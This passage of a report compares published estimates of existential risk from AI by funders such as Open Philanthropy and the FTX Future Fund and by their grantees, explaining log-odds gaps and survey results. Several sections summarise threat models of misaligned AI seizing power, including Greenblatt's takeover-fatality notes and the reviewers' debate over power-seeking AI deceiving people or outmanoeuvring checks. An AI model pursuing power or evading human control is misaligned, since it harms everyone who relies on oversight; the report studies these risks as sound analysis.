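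Musk's estimate is also difficult to interpret because he has funded work on the dangers of AI and founded xAI, a company competing to develop it. His estimate could reflect either role.

The list has no entry for Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz. A personal estimate would matter less for Moskovitz's grantees than for Tallinn's, because Coefficient's staff choose Moskovitz's grantees. The 5% to 50% range from Open Philanthropy's 2023 panel is the better benchmark for them, even though it is old.

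### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which no longer exists, made the clearest statement of any donor on AI risk. It was the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, and it published those views so that entrants knew what they had to change.

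The fund estimated a 15% probability that, if someone developed AGI by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control over it. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned.

Open Philanthropy asked its panel almost the same question a few months later. The Future Fund's 15% falls within the panel's range, close to the geometric mean of the endpoints. It is a reasonable benchmark for what the fund's grantees said in 2022, but it isn't evidence about present incentives, because nobody can now hope to get money from the fund.

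### Which figures are precise enough

Musk's and Buterin's estimates are too vague to serve as benchmarks, and only some of Tallinn's are usable. His 33% to 50% is the best available comparison for grantees who give a figure for this century. His claim that the risk is in double digits is a safer benchmark, which a grantee's estimate of 1% clearly contradicts but one of 15% may not. Using his 2023 range requires an assumption about how many generations of models are still to come. His 80% assumes that he has stopped working on AI risk, so it can be compared only with estimates that assume the same, which grantees are unlikely to offer.

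| Donor | Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Use as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, in Aird's database (by May 2023) | Existential catastrophe, perhaps only from AI | This century | None | 33% to 50% | Rough |
| Tallinn, on The Cognitive Revolution (2023) | "Life ending disaster" | One tenfold increase in training compute | The increase happens | 1% to 50%, with 7% as a single number | Only after conversion |
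| Tallinn, on Manifold (April 2026) | "Doomed", undefined | None given | He stops working on AI risk | About 80% | Too vague |
| Musk (2024) | AI ends humanity | None given | None | 10% to 20% | Too vague |
| Buterin | p(doom), undefined | None given | None | About 10% | Too vague |
| FTX Future Fund (September 2022) | Existential catastrophe through loss of control over AGI | None given | AGI by 2070 | 15% | For statements made in 2022 |

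## Putting two estimates on the same terms

Carlsmith estimated a risk by 2070, Open Philanthropy's panel assumed that AGI arrives, and Tallinn gave a risk for each generation of models. Comparing these numbers directly would mostly show that the questions were different. Six differences matter: the event, the period, any condition, whether the speaker allows for future efforts to reduce the risk, whether the speaker has adjusted for other people's opinions, and the date of the estimate. Arithmetic can sometimes correct for the first three but rarely for the others, because the speaker would have to supply a second number that few people publish.

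### The event

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so a consistent person's estimate of extinction can't be higher than their estimate of existential catastrophe. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the chance of extinction and the degree of control AI would gain over the world, using sets of events that he thought resembled them. His figure for control was far larger than his figure for extinction, and he placed existential risk somewhere between the two.

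To turn a takeover estimate into an extinction estimate, multiply it by the chance of extinction if a takeover happens, then add the chance of extinction without one:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

People who estimate takeover risk often leave out the last term, which covers cases such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped design. Their result is therefore a minimum.

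Two estimates of the same outcome may cover different causes. An entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6% if someone develops AGI by 2070. Its estimate for all AGI-related catastrophes was about 12%. The other six points came from cases in which nobody loses control of an AGI, such as AI making other existential risks worse. Someone who held these views could honestly give either number, but would seem twice as worried if they gave the larger one.

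Sometimes the person giving an estimate hasn't said which causes it covers. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, Toby Ord put the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at one in ten. Michael Aird, whose database recorded Tallinn's estimate, discussed what that term includes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. It clearly includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against their operators' wishes. Aird couldn't tell whether it also includes systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, or that faithfully serve a malicious operator. He thought these might add substantially to the danger, so Ord's total for AI could be one in ten or noticeably more, and no formula can determine which.

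### The period

If a risk *r* recurs at each of *n* steps, the chance that it strikes at least once is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that surviving one step gives no evidence about the risk at the next. Natural disasters nearly meet both assumptions. Ord used this reasoning in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) to argue that natural risks must be small. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion.

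AI risk fits the assumptions badly. In the same interview, Ord said he didn't expect a catastrophe from AI in the next year but thought one could well happen within a hundred. According to Axios, many AI leaders and researchers believe the danger grows once AGI arrives. Spreading Ord's one in ten evenly over the century gives about 1% per decade, which misrepresents someone who thinks the risk comes later. Extending a short-term estimate over a longer period is worse. Hubinger put extinction within a decade at over 10%. Repeating a 10% risk every decade until 2100 gives 54%, but someone could agree with Hubinger about the next ten years and think humanity will be fairly safe after that if it survives them.

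The independence assumption causes a subtler error when the speaker is unsure of *r*. Compounding Tallinn's 7% over six generations of models gives 35%. Suppose instead that he thought the risk was equally likely to be 14% for every generation or zero for every generation. The average is still 7%, but the chance of catastrophe over six generations falls to 30%, because in half the cases there is no risk at all. Tallinn's range ran from 1% to 50%, so he was very uncertain.

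Two people estimating risk up to the same year may also date the catastrophe differently. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. For an asteroid, that could be the last day on which anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it. Someone who otherwise agrees with Ord but dates catastrophes by the deaths will give a lower figure for the same period. Ord's estimates also run to 2120, while many others stop at 2100.

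### The condition

An estimate that assumes AGI arrives by some year *T* converts to an unconditional one as follows:

P(catastrophe by *T*) = P(AGI by *T*) × P(catastrophe by *T* given AGI by *T*)

Here "catastrophe" means one that requires AGI. Ord got his 10% estimate by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. A reader who compared his conditional 20% with someone else's unconditional 10% would see a disagreement where there might be none.

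The FTX Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built by 2070. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so its chance for 2070 should lie between those figures. Multiplying by 15% gives an overall risk of between 3% and 9%. A straight line between the two dates gives a 39% chance of AGI by 2070 and an overall risk of 5.8%, close to Carlsmith's original 5%. Before this conversion, the fund's figure was three times his. The fund's question set no deadline for the catastrophe, though, so the 5.8% includes disasters after 2070 that follow from AGI built before then.

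The panel's range can't be converted the same way. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked about AGI by 2043 in the contest's other question, so the panelists' published answers don't include a probability of AGI by 2070. Even if the dates matched, multiplying the lowest answers to the two questions would assume that the same person gave both, which can't be checked because the panel was anonymous. It is better to leave the panel's range as it is and convert other people's figures to its terms.

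### Expected efforts to reduce the risk

Ord's one in six for total existential risk is his best guess after allowing for what he expects people to do to prevent it, whereas his one in three assumes business as usual. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought people would probably remove one before pulling the trigger and could remove both with a serious effort.

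He expects people to respond because the two largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, should become harder to ignore as the technologies mature. Near misses would show how powerful the technologies are, and people who are already worried might persuade others before then.

Ord gave two reasons for making the best guess his main figure. A probability normally means the chance that something will happen, and "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending and attention stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present rate, which are very different futures. He admitted one drawback, which is that the estimate depends partly on whether people take his advice. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that one in three might in some sense deserve to be the headline, because it shows how much risk people could remove.

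A charity explaining why its work matters has the same reason to quote a business-as-usual figure. If its funder has published a best guess, the charity will look more alarmed even when the two agree completely. A fair comparison uses best guesses from both, which is possible only if each says which kind of figure it is giving. Doubling Ord's 10% for AI would be a guess, because his factor of two comes from figures that cover every existential risk, and he didn't divide the one in three by cause.

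### Adjusting for other people's views

Aird distinguishes a person's "independent impression", which is what they would believe if they set aside everyone else's opinions, from the view they hold after considering those opinions. He wrote that merely learning Ord's estimates moved his own views quite significantly towards them. It is reasonable to move towards the view of someone who has thought about a subject for longer, but doing so makes Aird's estimate less informative about how much his reasoning agrees with Ord's.

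Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% already includes an adjustment of this sort. He expects detailed stories about the future usually to turn out wrong, and the people around him were worried about AI. He says he tried "hazily" to allow for both. Both are reasons to lower the estimate, so the arguments alone presumably suggested more than 5% to him, but he doesn't say how much more.

Suppose a grantee's own reading of the arguments suggests a 50% risk, and a funder's estimate is 5%. If she takes the simple average of the two, she will publish 27.5%. Outsiders will then see a gap of 22.5 percentage points between her and the funder, when their separate reasoning led to a gap of 45. They can't recover her 50% from the published number without knowing how much weight she gave the funder.

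A grantee might move towards a funder's figure out of intellectual modesty or to please the funder. The published number would be the same either way, so agreement alone doesn't show that money influenced the estimate. In the comments under his post, Aird raised a similar problem, that later estimates might match Ord's because Ord was about right or because everyone had anchored on him.

### The date of the statement

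Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in thirteen months, so even a year between two statements can produce a gap between their estimates. The best remedy is to compare statements made close together, because nobody has a reliable formula for updating an old estimate.

Occasionally the person who made an estimate later updates it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord said that he had rounded his original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved far. He saw many changes in AI risk but no clear direction. Racing between companies had raised the risk, government interest had lowered it, and the shift to language models had done some of both. A reader can therefore treat one in ten as roughly his view in early 2024, but it would be unsafe to assume the same for late 2026. One of his reasons for seeing no clear direction was that language models weren't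 inherently agents, and AI companies have since built many agents out of them.

Ord also separates changes in a risk from changes in what people know about it. For example, cutting carbon emissions lowered the danger from climate change, while better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon showed that the danger had been lower all along. A grantee's 2026 figure might exceed a funder's 2022 figure even if the two agree today, because AI has become more dangerous or because new evidence has shown how dangerous it already was.

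### The log-odds gap

Once two figures describe the same thing, the remaining question is how far apart they are. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The *log-odds gap* is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two people's odds. With *g* for the grantee's probability and *f* for the funder's:

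gap = ln(*g* / (1 − *g*)) − ln(*f* / (1 − *f*))

A positive gap means the grantee is more worried. Subtracting one probability from the other is simpler but gives misleading results near 0 and 1.

| Funder's figure | Grantee's figure | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 | 2.40 |
| 41% | 50% | 9 points | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | 1.1 | 2.40 |

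Subtraction gives the same difference for all three pairs. The ratio is large for 1% and 10% but close to 1 for 90% and 99%, even though that disagreement is equally large, since the chance of escaping catastrophe falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. The log-odds gap is the same for both of these pairs.

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is *k* times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise multiplies a person's odds by *k*, whatever those odds were, which adds ln *k* to their log-odds. A gap of 2.40 in log-odds corresponds to a *k* of 11, so the funder would need evidence of that strength to reach the grantee's estimate.

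The measure is undefined for estimates of 0% or 100%. It also magnifies careless rounding near those extremes. The gap between 0.5% and 1% is about 0.7, the same as between 33% and 50%, though few people giving an offhand answer would distinguish 0.5% from 1%.

A gap between two estimates means little unless it is larger than the imprecision of the estimates themselves. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for his 10% on AI is a shift of 1.2 to 1.4 in log-odds. Aird thought even that sounded too precise for the subject. Carlsmith published 5%, but his own estimate varied between 1% and 10%, a shift of up to 1.7 from the published figure. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than 1 means the two figures are close, and a gap of more than 2 means they are far apart. If the benchmark is a range, the gap should be measured from its nearer end,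 and a figure inside the range has a gap of zero.

On this scale, Ord's business-as-usual figure is 0.9 above his best guess. Confusing the two would create a gap almost as large as the maximum that counts as "near", even without any real disagreement.

### Carlsmith beside the panel

Every catastrophe in Carlsmith's six-premise argument requires APS systems, so dividing his 2021 estimate by his 65% chance that they become feasible by 2070 gives his risk on that condition:

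5.1% ÷ 65% = 7.9%, or about 8%

Carlsmith's unconverted estimate of 5% equals the lower end of the 5% to 50% range that Open Philanthropy (2023) reported. His converted estimate of 8% is inside the range, 0.5 above the lower end in log-odds and 2.4 below the upper end.

The conversion isn't exact. The panel's condition was that someone develops AGI, whereas Carlsmith's first premise is only that building his kind of system becomes possible and affordable. Also conditioning on his second premise, that there are strong incentives to build such systems, might be a closer match. Dividing 5.1% by 52%, his probability that both premises hold, gives about 10%. The panel's AGI can do nearly all valuable work, which Carlsmith's systems needn't be able to do, and someone might think that a more capable system is also more dangerous. Allowing for catastrophes after 2070, as the panel's question did,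 would raise his figure again.

These corrections probably all move Carlsmith's estimate further into the range, so the conclusion that it falls within the range is more reliable than the 8% figure. But any claim about his exact position, such as that he was among the least worried people at Open Philanthropy in 2021, would depend on corrections that nobody can make.

### From takeover to extinction

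Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, another user asked him how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris replied that he put the probability of AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and that he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow.

Greenblatt had set out his view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By takeover he means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power without obtaining it through honest trade with people. He guesses that this would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time, and that about half of the people now alive would die on average. Combining the two men's figures gives:

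35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%

Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from industrial expansion. AI systems that expanded production as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere, and he puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 15%. He adds smaller amounts for systems that actively want people dead and for killing during the takeover itself. He doesn't go higher because keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks some such motive is about 85% likely. A commenter on his post put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

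The two estimates cover different periods. Shlegeris's is for a takeover within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes in the following 300 years. The 9% is therefore the chance of a takeover by about 2036 that leads to extinction within 300 years of it. It doesn't answer the forum user's question. If the inputs are right, the chance of extinction through takeover in the next ten years is at most 9%, since some of those extinctions would come later. The 9% also leaves out takeovers after 2036 and extinction by other routes, so it isn't an estimate for the century either.

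Greenblatt's 25% is an average over takeovers at any time, and he thinks weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill large numbers of people because it would be harder for them to secure power otherwise. If early takeovers tend to involve weaker systems, 25% may be too low a multiplier for the ten years Shlegeris had in mind. Greenblatt calls his notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

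The conversion is still worth making. In log-odds, 9% is 1.7 below 35%, so comparing Shlegeris's 35% directly with a funder's estimate of extinction would create most of a "far" gap just because the two estimates are for different events.

### When to refuse a conversion

Some pairs of figures should stay unconverted. The following rules cover the common cases:

- Refuse if the speaker hasn't identified the event. Amodei's 25% could refer to extinction or something much milder, and choosing one would put words in his mouth.
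- Don't borrow a missing probability from someone else unless the speaker has endorsed it. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt, which justifies combining their numbers. Dividing a grantee's estimate by Carlsmith's 65% would mix Carlsmith's opinion into the grantee's.
- Use the repeated-risk formula only when the speaker described a risk that recurs, as Tallinn did. Don't use it to stretch a figure for one decade into a figure for the century.
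- Keep vague figures vague. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" can give a lower limit after conversion but never a single number.
- Don't convert between a best guess and business as usual, or between an adjusted view and an independent impression, unless the same person has given both.
- Try the plausible extremes of any number you had to assume, and refuse if they change the answer. If Shlegeris had said nothing about extinction, a reader might have assumed that anywhere from 10% to 90% of takeovers end in it. His 35% would then become anything from 3.5% to 31.5%. Beside a funder who put extinction at 10%, he could look less worried by 1.1 or more worried by 1.4, and the comparison would reveal only what the reader had assumed.

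## Funder staff and grantees answering the same question

In May 2021, staff at Open Philanthropy and researchers at several organisations it funded answered two questions about AI risk in a survey run by Rob Bensinger, who worked at one of the funded organisations, MIRI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger 2021) reports 44 replies from about 117 recipients. Everyone answered the same wording in the same month, so readers can compare the funder's staff and its grantees directly.

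### The 2021 survey

Both questions were about how likely it is that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research in the research question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in the misalignment question.

Bensinger explained the research question with a thought experiment. Respondents could imagine an otherwise identical world in which ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated brains, spend the equivalent of 200 years on AI safety well before anyone builds AGI, and then estimate how likely our future is to be drastically worse than that world's. The research question covers only the danger that more technical research could remove. The misalignment question also covers cases in which no technical solution is possible, or in which one exists but companies don't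 use it.

By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had made grants to four of the surveyed organisations: MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Their answers therefore count as grantee figures. OpenAI fits the definition of a grantee least well, because investors had given it far more than Open Philanthropy had, and Bensinger also sent the survey to people who had recently left the company.

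Bensinger removed the names but released every answer, with the respondent's affiliation if they had given one. The medians below come from those answers. The gaps are in log-odds. A gap under 1 is near and one over 2 is far, and a minus sign means the grantees were less worried than the funder staff.

| Group | People | Research question, median | Gap | Misalignment question, median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
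| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | – | 42.5% | – |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | −0.65 | 15% | −1.43 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | −0.40 | 26% | −0.74 |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | +2.94 | 70% | +1.15 |

Only two people gave CHAI or Berkeley as their affiliation. They answered 15% and 63% to the misalignment question, so the median would be far from both answers.

The result is clearest for MIRI, where every respondent gave a higher estimate than every Open Philanthropy respondent on both questions. On the misalignment question, the four people at Open Philanthropy answered 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%, and the lowest answer from MIRI was 66%. On the research question, the highest answer from Open Philanthropy was 25% and the lowest from MIRI was 26%. If the two groups had the same spread of views, the chance that all five MIRI answers to one question exceeded all four from Open Philanthropy would be 1 in 126.

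The gap between FHI and Open Philanthropy is much less reliable, even though −1.43 looks larger than MIRI's +1.15. If each of the four Open Philanthropy answers to the misalignment question is paired with each of the ten from FHI, Open Philanthropy's answer is higher in 20 of the 40 pairs, FHI's is higher in 16, and four are ties. On the research question, Open Philanthropy's answer is higher in 21 pairs and FHI's in 17, with two ties. The medians differ because six of the ten FHI answers to the misalignment question lie between 10% and 15%, and none of Open Philanthropy's do. The other four FHI answers run from 40% to 56%. FHI's staff disagreed with each other about as much as Open Philanthropy's did.

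Treating the funder's answers as a range leads to the same conclusion. FHI's medians fall inside Open Philanthropy's range on both questions, so its gap is zero. MIRI's median is 0.85 above the top of the range on the misalignment question and 2.48 above it on the research question.

MIRI's median is thus close to its funder's on one question and far from it on the other. Most of the difference comes from the funder's staff. All four Open Philanthropy respondents gave a lower answer to the research question, where their median was 17.5%, compared with 42.5% on the other question. One of them explained that work on how companies deploy AI seemed very important but didn't count as technical research. MIRI's median was higher on the research question even though three of its five respondents gave that question the lower answer, so the increase is partly an artifact of using medians.

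A technical research group would be most likely to exaggerate on the research question, which asks how much humanity stands to lose by doing too little of that group's work. Most of MIRI's respondents were slightly or considerably less worried on that question than on the other one. Their answers to both were extreme by Open Philanthropy's standards, which suggests general pessimism about AI more than an attempt to promote research.

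### How respondents read the questions

Respondents could interpret the same question differently. "Drastically less than it could have been" is looser than "existential catastrophe", and one respondent pointed out that it could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. Another respondent, at FHI, answered 50% to the misalignment question but thought 15% might be right on the narrowest plausible reading. Most of the difference came from futures in which nobody ever develops AI advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes.

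One Open Philanthropy respondent who answered 50% was counting the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy, so that even a well-behaved system would end up shaping them arbitrarily, but doubted that Bensinger had such cases in mind. If this person had left those cases out and answered, say, 15%, Open Philanthropy's median would have been 25%, FHI's gap would have shrunk to −0.64, and MIRI's would have grown to +1.95. With four people in the group, one person's reading of a phrase can move a gap by 0.8.

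Both questions also leave out some ways in which AI could ruin the future. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a similar population in August 2020, and 75 of 135 researchers replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Three of the scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. The others included wars that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse and scenarios that the survey didn't describe. For a typical respondent, an estimate of misalignment risk might therefore cover only about half of the existential risk from AI.

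The 2020 survey went to staff at Open Philanthropy as well as at MIRI, FHI and CHAI, but its published results aren't broken down by organization. Respondents were also told to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so the survey doesn't estimate how likely one is. Its results do show how little respondents agreed about the cause. For every scenario, at least one respondent put the probability that it was the cause at 70% or more, and nearly every respondent gave at least one scenario 10% or less.

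### Who replied, and to whom

Bensinger warned readers against strong conclusions, since people's views may have affected whether they replied. Of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey, five replied and named MIRI as their affiliation. Across the whole survey, 17 respondents gave no affiliation. One of them answered only with ranges, and the rest gave answers from 3% to 95% on the misalignment question. If two or three of the most worried respondents who gave no affiliation had worked at Open Philanthropy, its staff's answers would overlap with those from MIRI.

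Respondents also knew that Bensinger, who collected the answers, worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and he saw their names before he removed them. He acknowledged that this might have pushed answers up. The pressure would have been strongest on his own colleagues, so part of MIRI's gap could come from answering a co-worker. He checked whether MIRI's staff were especially likely to reply and found a small difference at most. They made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of those who gave an affiliation.

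In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents, or 58%, did so. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017 and that his prediction had also been too confident.

The survey is more than five years old and FHI closed in 2024, so it is mainly of historical interest, but the Open Philanthropy answers are still informative about the funder. They ranged from 6% to 50% on the misalignment question, close to the range of about 5% to about 50% from the anonymous contest panel two years later. The questions were different and some people may have answered both, but the similarity makes it less likely that either range came from one eccentric respondent.

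### Carlsmith's premises with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy also asked people outside the organisation to give their own probabilities for Joe Carlsmith's six premises. According to Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, twelve reviewers let him publish their comments and numbers, and an academic economist declined.

The reviewers knew that the funder would see their answers. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is a completed copy of their questionnaire. It includes instructions to email the answers to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who would normally pass them on to Carlsmith. Reviewers were asked for rough probabilities, which the questionnaire explained through bets. Someone thinks an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event, with a $10,000 prize either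 way.

Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to answer nearly the same questions. Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022 and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the project. Carlsmith discloses the payment for the superforecasters but doesn't say whether the twelve invited reviewers were paid.

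The table gives each person's probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and their overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The last column is the difference in log-odds between that overall probability and Carlsmith's original 5%.

| Reviewer | Systems possible | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Over $1 trillion damage | Power lost for good | Catastrophe | Overall | Gap |
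|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | −12.48 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | Well under 1% | Well under 0.1% | <0.001% | Below −8.57 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | −2.57 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | −2.35 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | −1.65 |
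| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | −0.95 |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | −0.95 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | −0.37 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | +0.63 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | +0.95 |
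| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | +2.10 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | +3.56 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95%, covering the remaining steps | >77% | Above +4.15 |

The twelve reviewers' median estimate is 2.75%, a little over half of Carlsmith's 5%. Four gave estimates far below his, three far above it, and five near it. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the balance between high and low estimates partly reflects whom it invited, though it did not invite only people who would agree with Carlsmith.

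Two of the reviewers worked at organisations that appear in Bensinger's survey. Soares, at MIRI, gave more than 77%, and Garfinkel, at FHI, gave 0.4%. Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations, and both men were writing for its staff. Yet their estimates were more than 6 apart in log-odds, with Soares's higher than that of Carlsmith, the funder's own author, and Garfinkel's lower, so neither can have been copying Carlsmith's number.

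Lifland's and Levinstein's gaps need a correction for date, because Carlsmith had already raised his own estimate to more than 10% when he added their reviews to his post in October 2022 and July 2023. Measured from 10%, Lifland's gap is 1.35 and Levinstein's is 0.20, and the real gaps would be smaller still. Lifland's gap looks large in the table but was moderate by the time his review appeared.

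### What the reviewers disagreed about

Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's. He thought the dangerous kind of AI was less likely to arrive by 2070, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. His estimate of the chance that damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power was half of Carlsmith's. His estimate of the chance that such a loss would be a catastrophe was just over half of Carlsmith's, since uncontrolled systems might have values close to ours.

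His main argument was that society could correct a misaligned AI, because it already contains powerful agents with bad aims that keep each other in check. He gave China as an example of a misaligned agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and Amazon as a milder one. A rogue AI would appear alongside many other capable systems, including ones built for cyber defence, and governments could also stop shipments of computer chips or destroy data centres. He thought a takeover would need either a single system that suddenly got far ahead of all others, or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

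Carlsmith replied that neither was necessary. No single human has taken over the world, and people constantly hold each other in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless beside humans as a group. Many competing AI systems could leave humanity in the same position. Their failures could also be correlated without any conspiracy, because if nobody has worked out how to build a system that won't seek power, everyone who builds an advanced system will build a dangerous one. He granted that tools and weaker AI systems might protect people, but he saw this as a temporary fix unless someone learned to build advanced systems that were both safe and competitive.

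Lifland objected that the report's structure, a chain of steps towards disaster, encourages readers to ask whether one particular AI system will overpower humanity. He thought they should ask how the world could reach a state in which no company or government anywhere releases such a system, and compared this to looking for winning positions in a board game. If safe states are hard to reach, very high probabilities of failure are reasonable. Carlsmith agreed that such states mattered but thought a wider focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing obedient AI.

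Soares also expected society to respond poorly. He thought it could fail to solve even a fairly easy technical problem, and that few AI systems would be strong enough to cause a serious warning accident but too weak to cause a full catastrophe. Kokotajlo had similar doubts about warnings. His answer also depended on the method used. Multiplying his six probabilities gives 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted long chains of steps. The difference is 0.9 in log-odds, almost a full "near" gap.

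At the other extreme, Thorstad disagreed mostly on two steps. He gave a 0.1% chance to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 0.5% chance to large-scale damage becoming a permanent loss of power. He wanted a stronger positive argument that capable systems would seek power at all. His final estimate is one in five million, which is too small for the exact size of his disagreement to mean much.

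### The superforecasters' low total

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first half of his argument and much lower ones to the second. Their medians imply a 42% chance that dangerous systems become possible, that people have strong reasons to build them and that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's numbers. But they thought only one such situation in four would lead to a trillion dollars of damage, and only one in twenty of those would end with humanity losing power for good. They rated the last three steps together about fifty times less likely than he did.

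Carlsmith regards part of this difference as philosophical. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, against his 95%, and he sees no reason why skill in predicting events should help with that judgement. Even without this step the disagreement is large, since their medians imply a 0.5% chance of takeover by 2070, compared with 5.4% from his numbers.

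Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six steps gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, while their median overall estimate was 1%. A product of medians need not match the median of individual products, and the questionnaire also asked them directly whether the chain of steps had biased their answers. The 1% is the better figure to use because it summarises their answers to the whole question. By then Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%, so the superforecasters' median was at least 2.4 lower in natural log-odds.

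A further set of questions in the same project produced a very different comparison with Open Philanthropy's panel. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. This is just inside the panel's range for almost the same question, which had no 2200 deadline.

So the superforecasters appear far below their funder on one question but in agreement with someone there on another. Their 6% estimate is higher because it assumes AGI, which they thought only 40% likely by 2070, allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and does not break the question into a chain of steps. Removing the AGI assumption lowers the estimate to 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%, which is still more than the 1% they gave for power-seeking AI by 2070. Anyone who cites the superforecasters to prove that the funder's staff are alarmists should specify which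 of these figures they mean.

The procedure made the aggregate more considered than an ordinary poll. Forecasters first worked alone and wrote reviews. They then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could question each other and revise their numbers. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast. But the superforecasters' track record is on short-range questions, and Carlsmith was unsure how much weight to give it for 2070. He lowered his confidence in his own view only a little, because he had already expected them to be less worried than he was and their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

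Estimates from a superforecaster on a one-off project are weaker evidence about funding pressure than estimates from an organisation that hopes to renew its grant. But the project shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for estimates well below those of its own staff, and that Carlsmith publicised them while he still worked there.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to have people on both sides answer the same questions. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the 169 participants came from each group.

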